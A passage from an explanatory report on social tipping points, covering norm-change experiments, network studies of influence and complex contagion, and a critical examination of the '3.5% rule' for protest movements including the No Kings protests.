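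Simulations of this model predicted that societies would almost always change by themselves if the tipping threshold was below 35% and rarely if it was much higher. This threshold is the share of other people who must switch before switching becomes worthwhile, whereas the 25% in the naming experiment was the size of a planted group. Everall and colleagues cite both experiments as evidence that a minority of 25% to 30% can bring along the majority, but Andreoni and colleagues didn't test minorities of different sizes.

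Six societies played each version of the game.

| Version of the game | Tipping threshold | Societies that switched to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty for a mismatch | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
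| Ten members instead of 20 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early switchers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant feedback on choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four versions. Andreoni and colleagues had used data from the experiment to set some of its values, which gave it an advantage, but it also did well when they fitted it to half of the versions and used it to predict the others. The model also matched the outcome of every group in the naming experiment. So researchers can predict tipping when they know exactly what everyone gains and loses, which they hardly ever know outside a laboratory.

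In the baseline societies, no more than 20% of people ever chose green at the same time, even when almost everyone would have preferred a green norm. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler call this a conformity trap in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*. When participants could set the penalties themselves, they could have escaped the trap by choosing low ones, but they raised the penalties over time. Those who still preferred blue began by punishing anyone who chose green. People who preferred green then set high penalties as well, to avoid the cost of a messy transition. Participants who had just lost a lot of money in a mismatch were especially likely to do this.

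The poll's effect is probably the most encouraging result for a small group. In round 14, when most people were likely to prefer green, participants could say which colour they would rather have as the norm, and everyone saw the result. The poll changed nobody's payoffs and added no committed people, yet five of the six societies switched, compared with none in the baseline. Public information about how preferences had developed in other societies worked nearly as well. The working paper reports that nine of the 12 societies in these two versions switched, but Andreoni and colleagues give the total as ten in a later summary. A small group may therefore gain more leverage by showing people what their neighbours want than by putting the same effort into recruiting.

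Research by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn offers some evidence of this outside the laboratory. In one study, telling Saudi men what other men really thought about women working outside the home raised the share who accepted help finding work for their wives by nine percentage points. In another, 33% of people who heard that Donald Trump had won their county were willing to donate publicly to an anti-immigration group, compared with 20% of those who heard that Hillary Clinton had. Neither study shows a population tipping, but both suggest that people hold back when they misjudge what others think, and that correcting the mistake can help very different causes.

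More information didn't always help. In one version of the San Diego experiment, participants could immediately see everyone's choices but, unlike with the poll, not everyone's preferences. They tried green less often than in the baseline, and only one society switched. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that the rapid feedback discouraged potential leaders by showing them that almost everyone else was still choosing blue.

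Rewarding leaders had mixed results. Andreoni and colleagues offered a bonus to the four people in each society who had most often chosen whichever colour was dominant at the end. In every society, a group then pushed for green, but only half of the societies switched. The bonus gave the boldest people a reason to start but did little for the slightly more cautious people who had to follow them. A cascade can stall at that point, as it does in Granovetter's crowd when nobody has a threshold of 1.

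Most of the people who started the change would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout, even in societies that switched. These people tended to be more comfortable with risk and to dislike conformity. In the versions with ten members, half of the societies switched to the better option, but the transition took so long that average earnings were the lowest in the whole experiment.

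### When the choice shows which side you are on

The students in San Diego cared about blue or green only for what each colour paid. *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, by Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, tested what happens when people do have feelings about the options. The experiment ran online around the 2020 US presidential election, and the analysis covered 805 participants in 68 groups. Each group began with 12 people, either all Democrats or all Republicans, who were not told that they shared a party.

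In each round, the software paired participants, and each one chose between two buttons. A match earned both players 200 points and a mismatch earned them 50. Five rounds counted for payment, at 100 points to the dollar. Before each new round, participants saw what ten members of the group had just chosen. In about half of the groups, the buttons were labeled @ and #. In the others, one button showed a triumphant Joe Biden and the other a triumphant Donald Trump, but the pictures did not affect earnings.

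Once a group had settled on one button, the researchers changed the incentives for a random half of its members. These people now earned 350 points whenever they chose the other button, whatever their partner did. The rest of the group still earned money only by matching their partner's choice.

With the neutral symbols, the change spread well beyond those with the new incentive. At the end of the game, 94% of the people with the incentive were choosing the new button, and so were 76% of the others. Ehret and colleagues measure this spread as "spillover", which is zero if the final share choosing the new option equals the share who had an incentive to choose it, and one if everybody chooses it. Spillover averaged 0.69 in the neutral groups.

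With the political pictures, the spillover disappeared. At the end, only 66% of the people with the new incentive and 22% of the others were choosing the new button. The other third of those with the incentive were giving up at least $1.50 in any round that counted, apparently because they didn't want to press a picture of the other side's candidate. The groups never settled on a new norm, and frequent mismatches cost them money until the game ended.

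About a third of each political group took the money and switched, well above the quarter that was enough in the naming experiment, but the rest did not follow. Those who refused the money acted as a committed opposition, which can block a tipping point.

The political pictures had made it easier to form a norm. Every Republican group quickly settled on the Trump picture and every Democratic group on the Biden picture, while the neutral groups took longer to agree. Participants with stronger feelings for one party and against the other were less likely to switch later. This suggests that loyalties from outside the game mainly caused the result, though Ehret and colleagues found some signs that groups that agreed quickly were harder to change.

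This was a severe test, because few campaigns ask people to endorse a rival candidate in the weeks around a bitter election. But people only had to press a button in an anonymous game, and identity was still enough to stop the groups from tipping. Ehret and colleagues mention a more serious case from Kenya, where a council of local leaders in the Meru district banned female genital cutting in the 1950s. Many people apparently saw the council as a puppet of the colonisers, and the ban seems to have made them more attached to the practice.

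Efferson, who also worked on the election experiment, argues that a tipping point may not exist where groups define themselves against each other. People's thresholds then cluster at the two extremes, leaving few people in the middle through whom a cascade could spread from one side to the other. Everall and colleagues reproduce such data from the United States, where 4,086 people stated how many others would have to support affirmative action before they would do so themselves. Many answered at one extreme or the other, so their position hardly depended on anyone else's. A campaign that wins over one side of such a divide may even make the other side more determined.

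Identity doesn't always hinder change. Ehret and colleagues point out that a campaign could promote different behaviours to groups that already want to differ from each other. Models also suggest that a moderate dislike of another group can sometimes help destabilise an old norm, provided people strongly want to fit in with their own group and the campaign targets only a small part of the population, such as 10%.

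### Giving money in Honduran villages

Most of these participants were American students or people who sign up for online studies. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports experiments in 134 Honduran villages. The villagers played a public goods game, in which each person decides how much money to put into a common pot that benefits everyone, including people who put in nothing.

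Giving split into a high path and a low path, divided at a contribution of about 5.75 lempiras. A village had an even chance of ending on the high path if about 60% of its players started above that line, and the chance rose steeply as that share increased.

A critical mass of 60% is a majority, so this result doesn't show a few people moving everyone else. The higher figure makes sense because people benefit from following a convention, such as using the same name as everybody else, whereas a selfish player in a public goods game can do better by keeping their money even when everybody else gives. The researchers also didn't plant generous players. Villages that started with more of them may have differed in other ways that kept giving high, so the result can't show what would happen if an organised group joined a less generous village.

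It is also unclear whether the dividing line is a tipping point in the usual sense. Behaviour normally moves away from a tipping point, but here contributions below the line tended to rise and those above it tended to fall. The researchers explain this with an evolutionary model in which people's contributions first move towards one level and then split into two paths.

### Why the averages come out near a quarter

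Although these experiments differ a lot, a review by Everall and colleagues found general agreement on a tipping threshold close to 25%. They searched for research published between 2001 and September 2023 on how norms and complex contagions spread through networks. Only about a dozen of the 60 studies they found had numbers they could use to estimate a threshold. These gave 86 results from models, experiments and historical data, including the naming experiment, the San Diego experiment and a study of changes in language over centuries. The average threshold was 24% in the models and 27% in the empirical studies, with tipping possible from 10% to 43%.

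The averages include only the 59 results in which more than half of the population ended up adopting the new behaviour. They therefore describe how far adoption had got in populations that went on to tip, and don't give the chance that a population at that level will tip. When Everall and colleagues included the other results, the average fell to 21%. In some of the cases that failed, adoption sped up at around 25% or below and then stalled, so a campaign that has reached a quarter of the population can't tell from the average whether adoption will tip or stall.

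The empirical results also don't support 25% as a safe target. Only 36% of the empirical tipping events had reached their threshold by the time a quarter of the population had adopted the behaviour. The 86 results aren't independent, since many come from the same paper. Everall and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and describe their work as a way to set an agenda for research.

Their definition of a threshold creates a more serious problem. They place it where adoption is accelerating fastest, so it includes people the original group has already converted. In most of the models, the behaviour started with one person or less than 5% of the population, and the threshold of about 24% came later. In the naming experiment, by contrast, the 25% consisted entirely of confederates. An organiser who equated the two figures could overestimate the number of activists needed several times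 over.

The definition can also find a threshold where none exists. Suppose that a fad spreads by simple contagion, so that a single contact with a user can be enough to make someone else adopt it. If people mix at random and nobody gives it up, the share of users, F, grows at a rate of

rF(1 − F)

where r sets the speed. This produces the familiar S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. One user is enough to start it, so there is no critical mass. The acceleration is

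r²F(1 − F)(1 − 2F)

which is greatest when 1 − 6F + 6F² = 0. The relevant solution is F ≈ 0.21. The method would therefore report a tipping threshold of 21% for a fad that has no tipping point.

Everall and colleagues tried to exclude simple contagion from their data, and they say their use of peak acceleration needs a better theoretical justification. Some of the thresholds they measured may well be real. But the method gives a threshold of 21% even for an ordinary S-shaped curve, so an average of 24% or 27% adds little support to the idea that a committed quarter of a population can tip the rest.

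## Does it matter who the members are and whom they know?

Most of the models and experiments described so far pair people at random, which makes any ten activists as useful as any other ten. In real life, people hear mostly from friends, relatives and colleagues. A group that can recruit only ten people in a town may therefore get quite different results depending on whether it recruits the ten most popular residents, ten neighbours on one street or ten strangers in separate districts.

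### Choosing whom to recruit first

*Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) treats the choice of whom to start with as a mathematical problem, known as influence maximisation. For example, a company can give free samples to k people and wants as many others as possible to end up using the product. In one version, each new user gets one chance to win over each contact and succeeds with a fixed probability.

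A computer can't check every possible group, because a town of 10,000 people contains about 10³³ different groups of ten. Kempe and colleagues proved that finding the best group is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that always does it in a reasonable time. But a simple "greedy" method comes fairly close. A computer simulates the spread from each candidate many times and picks the person who brings in the most users on average. It then adds the person who would bring in the most additional users, and repeats this step until it has k people.

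Apart from a small simulation error, the greedy group can expect to reach at least 63% as many people as the best possible group. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a recruit never adds more to a large group than to a smaller group within it. Suppose the best group would reach N people. Its k members could together close the gap between N and what the current recruits reach, so at least one of them could close 1/k of it. The greedy method does at least that well at every step, so after k steps the remaining gap is at most

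(1 − 1/k)ᵏN < N/e ≈ 0.37N

Kempe and colleagues tested the greedy method on a network of 10,748 physicists, with ties between co-authors. In a model where everyone had a random threshold, the method reached about 18% more people than choosing the physicists with the most ties. Many of the best-connected physicists had ties to one another, so recruiting all of them was partly redundant. In another model, where an idea had a 10% chance of spreading across each tie, choosing recruits at random worked better than choosing the best-connected physicists once there were more than 12 recruits.

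These tests simulated influence, and the method needs a map of who influences whom. Few small groups have such a map, so they look for people who seem influential.

### Do a few influential people drive change?

In 1955 the sociologists Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld argued that the mass media influence most people indirectly, through "opinion leaders", ordinary people whom their friends respected or considered well informed. Marketers embraced the idea, and Gladwell's *The Tipping Point* popularized a version of it.

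Watts and Dodds pointed out in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (2007) that influencing one's friends is different from changing a society. They simulated populations of 10,000 people who each influenced a random number of others, and called the 10% who influenced the most people "influentials". People adopted an innovation once a certain share of the people who influenced them had adopted it. When the average person influenced three others, an influential person influenced about six. Yet the cascades that influentials started were barely larger than average.

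The size of a cascade depended much more on the network as a whole than on the person who started it. An innovation couldn't spread through the population if people had too few ties, and if they had too many, a single adopter had little influence on anyone. Between these extremes, almost anybody could start a large cascade.

In one set of simulations, the average threshold was 18%. At that threshold, someone who listens to five people adopts once one of them does, because one-fifth is 20%. Someone who listens to six people needs two adopters, and someone who listens to 100 needs 18. Large cascades therefore spread mainly through easily influenced people who influenced others like themselves.

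Watts and Dodds also tried a much less equal network, in which the most influential person directly influenced 119 others. When large cascades were barely possible, influentials started cascades more than ten times the average size, although they directly influenced only about six times as many people as the average person. A small group might therefore gain a lot from a very well-connected recruit when a population is barely able to tip. But cascades in these networks were smaller overall, because most people had too little influence to keep them going.

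The simulations leave out celebrities and journalists, and Watts and Dodds say that only evidence from real populations can settle the question. But the simulations favored influentials in one respect, because whoever started the cascade was converted without any persuasion. A real campaign has to find influential people and persuade them, which may cost more than recruiting several ordinary people.

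### When one contact is not enough

In 1973 Granovetter argued that acquaintances are better than close friends at spreading things widely. Close friends tend to know the same people and hear the same news, while an acquaintance may belong to a different circle. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, accept this for news and disease but not for behaviour that is demanding, risky or controversial. A worker may hear about a strike from one acquaintance but join only after several colleagues have. Their participation makes the strike less risky and more respectable, and hearing from several people makes its prospects more believable than hearing repeatedly from one.

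Suppose 16 people sit around a table, numbered in order, and each knows the nearest two people on each side. Everyone will adopt an idea once two of their contacts have adopted it. Persons 1 and 2 adopt it first. Person 3 knows both of them and adopts it too. Person 4 knows 2 and 3 and does the same, and the idea spreads around the table in both directions.

Now suppose that person 1 also knows person 9, on the far side of the table. News would cross immediately and start spreading from there. But the idea can't cross by this tie alone, because person 9 has only one contact who has adopted it. It needs three ties: persons 1 and 2 must both know person 9, and one of them must also know person 10, who already knows 9. Once 9 and 10 have adopted the idea, it spreads to their neighbours.

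Centola and Macy call such a set of ties a wide bridge. If an idea needs a contacts, the first person on the far side needs a ties to people who have adopted it. The next person needs one fewer, because they also know the first, and so on. The bridge must therefore contain at least

a + (a − 1) + … + 1 = a(a + 1)/2

ties, which is three for an idea that needs two contacts and ten for one that needs four.

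Long ties can even hinder the spread of an idea if they replace local ones. If persons 5 and 6 lose touch, person 6 has only one contact who has adopted the idea (person 4), and so does person 7 (person 5). The idea stops there, at least in that direction. In Centola and Macy's simulations of 40,000 people, replacing some local ties with random ones sped up the spread of ideas that needed only a few contacts, but when the replacements passed a critical point, these ideas almost never spread.

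The greedy method also loses its guarantee when thresholds are fixed. At the table, recruiting person 1 alone brings in nobody, while adding person 2 brings in everybody, which is the opposite of diminishing returns. Kempe and colleagues showed that with fixed thresholds, no efficient method is guaranteed to come anywhere near the best choice, under the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

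*Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* assumes in its main results that people stick to their thresholds. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) found that long ties help if people sometimes adopt before reaching them. Suppose that at the table a single contact is enough 5% of the time. The tie to person 9 then has a 5% chance of converting them, followed by a 19% chance that at least one of their four neighbours also adopts after a single contact. Two adopters that close together can convert everyone else, so the tie succeeds about 1% of the time. In a large population, 100 such ties to different places would have about a 60% chance of at least one success, but a small group with five distant friends would have only about a 5% chance.

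Centola and Macy had also tried a version with some randomness and still found that random ties slowed the spread. But people in that version could abandon the behaviour by chance as well as adopt it, which may explain the difference.

### An experiment with health buddies

*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) tested the effect of clustering on 1,528 people recruited from health websites. Each participant had six or eight anonymous "health buddies" and received an email whenever one of them registered for an online health forum. The experiment used six pairs of networks, with 98 to 144 people in each network. In one network of each pair, a person's buddies tended to be each other's buddies too. In the other, people had the same number of buddies, but the links were random.

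After three weeks, an average of 54% of people in the clustered networks had registered, compared with 38% in the random ones. Registration also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. A second email made people significantly more likely to register, and a third had a smaller effect. The number of emails also matters to a group that needs its recruits to persist. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one email returned to the forum, compared with more than 30% of those who had received two and 40% of those who had received three.

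Each network started with a single person, so if everyone had needed two contacts, registration would never have spread. Encouragement from several people helped, but many participants didn't need it. This fits the noisy version of the theory better than the strict one. Registering for a website is also easy, and Centola expected clustering to matter more for difficult changes such as dieting or exercise, which the experiment didn't test.

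### Trials in schools and villages

For *Changing Climates of Conflict* (2016), Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow ran a much larger trial in 56 public middle schools in New Jersey, with 24,191 students. They mapped every school's social network and randomly chose half of the schools for an anti-conflict programme. In each of those schools, the programme encouraged a randomly selected group of 20 to 32 students, about 5% to 7% of an average school, to take a public stand against conflict.

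Over a year, disciplinary reports of student conflict were 25% lower than in the other schools, a figure Paluck and colleagues corrected from the 30% they first published. The effect was stronger where the group happened to include more "social referents", the students who attracted the most attention from their peers. Some of these students were themselves at the centre of conflicts.

This is good evidence that a few students can influence a school, and that it helps if they are prominent. Most of the reported conflict continued, so it isn't evidence of a tipping point. The students also had the support of a programme and their schools, which most activists lack.

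Mapping a network is expensive. A cheaper way to find well-connected people is to ask randomly chosen residents to name a friend and then recruit the friend. Suppose one person in a five-person hamlet is friends with the other four, who aren't friends with each other. A randomly chosen resident has 1.6 friends on average. But four of the five residents would name the popular one, so the person named has 3.4 friends on average.

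Airoldi and Christakis (2024) tested this method in 176 isolated villages in Honduras, where selected households received 22 months of health education. They randomly varied the share of households selected in each village and whether the selection was random or based on friends' nominations. With nominations, they needed fewer households to reach a given level of adoption across the village. Knowledge spread more easily than behaviour, as the theory of complex contagion would suggest. Everall and colleagues note that some of the treatments led to large increases in adoption once they reached 20% to 30% of the population.

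### Popular people or close-knit groups?

Everall and colleagues warn against relying on very well-connected people, arguing that they receive so much information that they may miss any one message, and that complex contagions depend more on wide bridges than on anyone's number of contacts. They suggest that ordinary people may be the most cost-effective recruits, and that targeting people with moderate thresholds can work better than targeting those most eager to change.

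The results from New Jersey and Honduras seem to contradict this advice, but both trials took place in small communities. In a school of about 430 students, several popular students probably share much of their audience, so other students see more than one of them take a stand. Popular people scattered across a country are less likely to share followers.

Suppose a group recruits two people with 100 contacts each. If they have no contacts in common, they can bring a piece of news to 200 people, but they can't convert anyone to an idea that people adopt only when two of their contacts have. If they share 50 contacts, the news reaches only 150 people, but the idea can convert 50. Spreading such an idea therefore requires the kind of overlap that wasted recruits among the physicists.

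It also matters whether people who haven't adopted a behaviour discourage others from adopting it. Centola and Macy give the example of littering, where someone may consider both the neighbours who refrain and those who don't. A well-connected person is then hard to convert, because they see many people who haven't changed their behaviour. With an urban legend, only the number of people who have repeated it may matter. Well-connected people are then among the first to believe it, and a campaign can reach them with little effort.

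Some people are so respected that their example alone can persuade others. Centola and Macy tested the effect of such people by letting one person in eight convert all their neighbours unaided, and found that complex contagions still needed wide bridges. But they also reduced everyone else's influence to keep the average constant, so their result is weak evidence about a town where a trusted doctor endorses a vaccine and everyone else is as persuasive as before.

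A group spreading news of a free clinic, then, should look for well-connected people in different circles. A group organising an illegal strike would usually do better to recruit several people in one workplace before moving on to the next. Members of a small group often know each other already, which helps with risky behaviour, but they also need several ties to the next cluster. Those ties don't have to be local. *Complex contagions* (2022) points out that social media can create wide bridges between groups that live far apart.

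## Does 3.5% of a population suffice to bring down a government?

Campaigners trying to bring down a government often cite the 3.5% rule, according to which no government can survive once 3.5% of its population has joined a protest against it. This figure is much smaller than the 25% from the naming experiment. Robson's BBC article *The '3.5% rule'* (2019) reported that campaigns reaching this level "have never failed to bring about change".

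The two figures measure different things. The confederates in the naming experiment had to convert everyone else in their group. The 3.5% are the people who turn up at one protest, and many of those who stay at home may already agree with them.

### Where the figure comes from

For their 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled a dataset of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory. According to the Commons Library, an online collection for activists, a campaign counted as a success if it fully achieved its goal within a year of its peak and its activities discernibly affected the outcome.

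For a nonviolent campaign, peak participation is the number of people observed at its largest event, usually a demonstration. For an armed campaign, it is the largest number of fighters. Suppose a million people march in January in a country of 40 million, and a different million march in February. Then 5% of the population has marched, but peak participation is only one million, or 2.5%.

Chenoweth compared each campaign's peak participation with the country's population and found that none above 3.5% had failed. Chenoweth presented the result, which built on earlier work by the political scientist Mark Lichbach, in a 2013 TEDx talk.

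The finding is weaker than it sounds, because in any such dataset someone can draw a line just above the largest campaign that failed, and no campaign above that line will have failed. The number of campaigns above the line also matters. If there were 20 and all of them succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, since at that rate 20 campaigns would all succeed about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

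### How a crowd could bring down a government

A crowd of this size can disrupt the economy and make it harder for the elite to carry on as before. It also suggests much broader support, since the Commons Library notes that movements usually have many more sympathisers than people on the streets. People the government relies on may then stop cooperating because they expect it to lose.

Chenoweth calls these people and their institutions "pillars of support". They include soldiers, civil servants, business leaders, trade unions and religious bodies. Chenoweth told the economist Paul Krugman in an interview, *Talking With Erica Chenoweth* (2025), that they don't have to change sides, because a ruler can't govern if enough of them refuse to cooperate. Peaceful crowds may win them over more easily, since more kinds of people can join and soldiers may recognise friends or relatives among the protesters.

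Any tipping point may lie within these institutions rather than in the population as a whole. An officer who refuses an order alone risks prison, but the risk falls as more officers refuse. A large crowd could start a cascade of refusals by persuading the first few officers that others will follow.

Chenoweth's recent example is South Korea, where the president declared martial law one night in December 2024. Trade unions called people to the parliament and threatened a general strike by morning. In Chenoweth's account, this convinced the generals and others around the president that the plan would fail. The parliament also voted that night to end martial law, so the unions were not the only reason it failed. But the case suggests that a credible threat to stop work can matter more than the exact size of the crowd.

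### Bahrain, Brunei and the missing failures

Chenoweth's *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, first published in 2020, describes the 3.5% figure as a summary of past cases and a rule of thumb. Chenoweth has never claimed that reaching it guarantees success. The paper adds that organisation, momentum and leadership are probably as important as numbers, and often come before a large turnout.

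The paper also reports that most successful mass nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%, so the figure isn't a critical mass in the usual sense. A Harvard Kennedy School profile of Chenoweth wrongly describes the rule as the observation that most successful movements reached at least that level.

Reaching 3.5% isn't always enough either. In Bahrain, a nonviolent movement that began in 2011 drew more than 6% of the population at its peak, but the monarchy survived. Chenoweth told Krugman that Saudi Arabia sent troops because Bahrain's own forces might defect. This fits the proposed mechanism and suggests that a government can defeat it by using foreign soldiers, who have fewer ties to the crowd. Replacing soldiers with machines might have a similar effect.

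Chenoweth also mentions Brunei, where about 4,000 people, roughly 4% of the population, joined an armed rebellion in the 1960s that failed too. The original dataset covers those years, so there was a counterexample before anyone had stated the rule. A supporter could limit the rule to nonviolent campaigns, which would exclude Brunei but not Bahrain. Both countries are small monarchies with powerful allies, so they may be unusual. But the exception for small monarchies was made only after the failures, and nobody knows what other exceptions the rule will need.

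Critics of the dataset have focused on failures it may have missed. A peaceful campaign that fails may leave little trace, unlike a failed armed rebellion, which usually attracts international attention. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) quotes Alexei Anisin's complaint that the data is "adversely incomplete" because it leaves out failed nonviolent revolutions and many successful violent ones. Fabrice Lehoucq identified 13 missing campaigns in South America, of which 11 were nonviolent. Only three of those 11 had succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the first version had omitted some cases, but replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria, and has since extended and updated the data.

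Dworschak tested how much such omissions could matter to the book's main claim, that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. In the 134 campaigns with complete data, 29 of the 50 nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 23 of the 84 violent ones. But once the analysis allowed for differences such as a campaign's size and the government's use of violence, the advantage of nonviolence was only borderline significant, with a p-value of about 0.07. Adding one failed nonviolent campaign usually raised the p-value above 0.1, the loosest threshold for statistical significance in common use.

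This doesn't show that violence works as well as nonviolence. The analysis compares campaigns of equal size, but the main advantage of nonviolent campaigns is supposed to be that they attract more people. When Dworschak stopped adjusting for size, the advantage of nonviolence grew and missing cases could less easily overturn it, but unmeasured differences between the campaigns could still explain it.

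Failed movements missing from the data probably weaken the 3.5% rule less than counting errors do, because historians are unlikely to overlook a movement that brought out one person in 30. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) points out that the data relies on accounts of very different movements, written in different periods and languages. In Brunei, counting 500 fewer people would have put the rebellion at 3.5%. Even for modern American protests, the highest credible estimate can be more than twice the lowest, so historical records can't support a threshold accurate to half a percentage point.

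### Does the crowd cause the collapse?

A large crowd may weaken a government, but it may also form because the government is already weak. If police have stopped making arrests and ministers are quarrelling in public, protest is safer and more likely to seem worthwhile.

Suppose that 50 campaigns face weak governments and 50 face strong ones. Weak governments fall 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time, whatever the size of the protests. Crowds above 3.5% form in 20 of the campaigns against weak governments and in none of the others. The results would look like this:

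| Peak participation | Campaigns | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3.5% | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Below 3.5% | 80 | 32 | 40% |

In this example, large crowds seem to more than double the chance of success, even though they have no effect on it. As in the real data, most successes come from campaigns that never reached 3.5%.

A crowd can even grow because the government has retreated. In Leipzig in 1989, the demonstrations became several times larger after the security forces held their fire. Since the dataset records only the peak, it may count people who joined once the danger had passed and the outcome was becoming clear.

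There is some evidence that size matters in its own right. In the regression that Dworschak reproduced, larger campaigns were more likely to succeed even after adjusting for population, level of democracy, state violence and the type of goal. Doubling the number of participants was associated with about 30% higher odds of success. The effect of a larger population was about as strong in the opposite direction, which suggests that the share of people taking part matters more than the number. But the regression assumes a smooth relationship, so it provides no evidence of a jump at 3.5%. It also can't adjust for unrecorded weaknesses in the government, such as officers who had privately decided not to shoot.

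Crowds probably have some effect, but the rule exaggerates the effect of size alone. None of the movements in the original data was trying to reach 3.5%. As Chenoweth told Krugman, they got there after a lot of other work, such as building alternative institutions and persuading officials to defect. A movement that uses social media to bring out the same number of people without this preparation may achieve much less.

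### Why campaigns now succeed less often

Campaigns have also become less successful since Chenoweth and Stephan collected their first data. More than 60% of nonviolent campaigns against autocratic governments succeeded in what Chenoweth described to Krugman as a golden era. The rate began to fall in the mid-2000s, and the decline was clear by the 2010s.

Chenoweth's main hypothesis is that governments have learned from earlier revolutions. The use of Saudi troops in Bahrain is one example. Another possible reason is that more countries now have elected leaders who weaken democracy from within. These leaders have millions of sincere supporters and can claim a mandate, unlike the ageing one-party governments of Eastern Europe. Because people get their news from different places, a single newspaper or broadcast may also be less able to show a whole country that the government is vulnerable.

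These explanations are hard to tell apart, but the Commons Library notes that violent campaigns have also become less successful. This fits better with the idea that governments have become harder to remove than with the idea that only peaceful protest has lost its power. In either case, a rule based on campaigns up to 2006 probably overstates a new campaign's chances of success.

### The No Kings protests

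The rule became popular in the United States during the No Kings protests against President Donald Trump, which began in June 2025. The country has about 340 million people, so reaching the threshold would take

0.035 × 340 million = 11.9 million

people on a single day.

The Crowd Counting Consortium, which Chenoweth helped to found, collects reports of protests across the country. It estimated that between 2 million and 4.8 million people took part on 14 June, according to Waging Nonviolence's *New data shows No Kings was one of the largest days* (2025). The consortium had crowd sizes for 82% of the events, and almost all of the others were in small towns. For the second protest, on 18 October, Morris's *Second "No Kings Day" protests the largest single-day political protest ever* (2025) gives a median estimate of 5 million. The organisers gave higher figures for both protests.

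| Date | Organisers' estimate | Independent estimate | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2025 | 5 million | 2–4.8 million | 0.6–1.5% |
| 18 October 2025 | 7 million | 5 million, at most 6.5 million | 1.5–2.1% |
| 28 March 2026 | More than 8 million | – | About 2.4% |

Education International's *Educators join millions for day of mass protest against the Trump Administration* (2026) attributes the March figure to organisers. ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) counted events instead of people, and found more demonstrations on that day than on any other in recent years. This supports the claim that the protest was exceptionally widespread, but not any particular headcount. Even if the organisers' figure is right, turnout was almost 4 million people short of 3.5% of the population.

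Reports of turnout at the fourth protest, on 17 October 2026, conflict. The San Francisco Bay Times, in *Fourth Nationwide No Kings Day of Action Focused on Voter Mobilization* (2026), reported a record 9 million. But Froomkin (2026), in *A quieter No Kings Day sends protesters to the polls*, called it "vastly smaller than the first three", and a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *‘No Kings’ Rallies Turn Focus to Voting* (2026) described many rallies as smaller than before. The lower accounts are more believable, partly because the organisers had designed the day to encourage early voting rather than draw large crowds. Even 9 million would be only 2.6% of the population.

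Even if the No Kings protests had reached 3.5% of the population, they might not have removed Trump. The rule comes from campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence, while many of the No Kings protesters wanted to change policies, defend the courts or win the next election. More than 77 million people had voted for Trump in 2024, over six times the number of protesters the rule requires. The protests couldn't reveal much hidden discontent, because polls and elections had already shown that the country was divided.

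Protests can still affect elections. Waging Nonviolence reports that places with higher protest turnout in 2009 and 2017 tended to give the opposition party more votes in the following midterms. In October 2026 a leader of Indivisible, one of the groups behind No Kings, said early voting was up 51% on 2022 in postcodes that had hosted an event, compared with about 32% overall. But those postcodes probably had more motivated voters to begin with, just as governments that face large crowds may already have been weak. The Democrats won the midterms, though the party that doesn't hold the presidency usually gains ground in them.

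Chenoweth also sees signs that American institutions are withdrawing cooperation. The US Chamber of Commerce, for example, sued the administration over a $100,000 fee for skilled-worker visas. The Chamber had commercial reasons to sue even without the protests, so it is hard to know how much the protests contributed.

### What a small core can do

In Brunei in the 1960s, 3.5% of the population was about 3,500 people, few enough that a determined organisation might conceivably have recruited them one by one. In the United States it is almost 12 million, more than the population of most American states. A small group cannot supply that many people itself, so the rule is of little use for judging how far a few committed members can go alone.

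A small core of organisers can still help a large crowd form. The June 2025 protest had about 2,150 events. If each took ten people to organise, 21,500 organisers brought out between 2 million and 4.8 million people, or roughly 90 to 220 each. This leverage was considerable, but it depended on millions of people who already opposed the president and were willing to protest on a Saturday.

Organisers can also make a protest safer. More than 130,000 people registered for an online No Kings training in nonviolence in July 2025. Before the October protest, organisers told participants not to bring weapons and to ignore provocateurs. Chenoweth mentions research finding that festive protests attract more people, partly because they are less frightening.

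A movement also has to keep going after its largest day. Solidarity, the Polish trade union, grew out of a strike by shipyard workers in Gdańsk in 1980 and within months had 10 million members, more than a quarter of Poland's population, although membership isn't the same as attendance at a single event. The government cracked down on the union and stayed in power until 1989. According to Chenoweth, even successful campaigns take a few years on average.

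Most successful movements never reached 3.5%, so a core group that treats the number as its main target may neglect more useful work. A few organisers trusted by dockers, civil servants or army officers might achieve more by preparing them to refuse orders than by adding another 100,000 people to a march.

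## Can a tipping point be foreseen and triggered on purpose?

A small group that wants to tip a population needs to know roughly when a push will work and what kind to use. Kuran argued that revolutions surprise people because so many hide their opinions. But some social outcomes are hard to predict even when everyone is open about their opinions.

### The same songs in eight worlds

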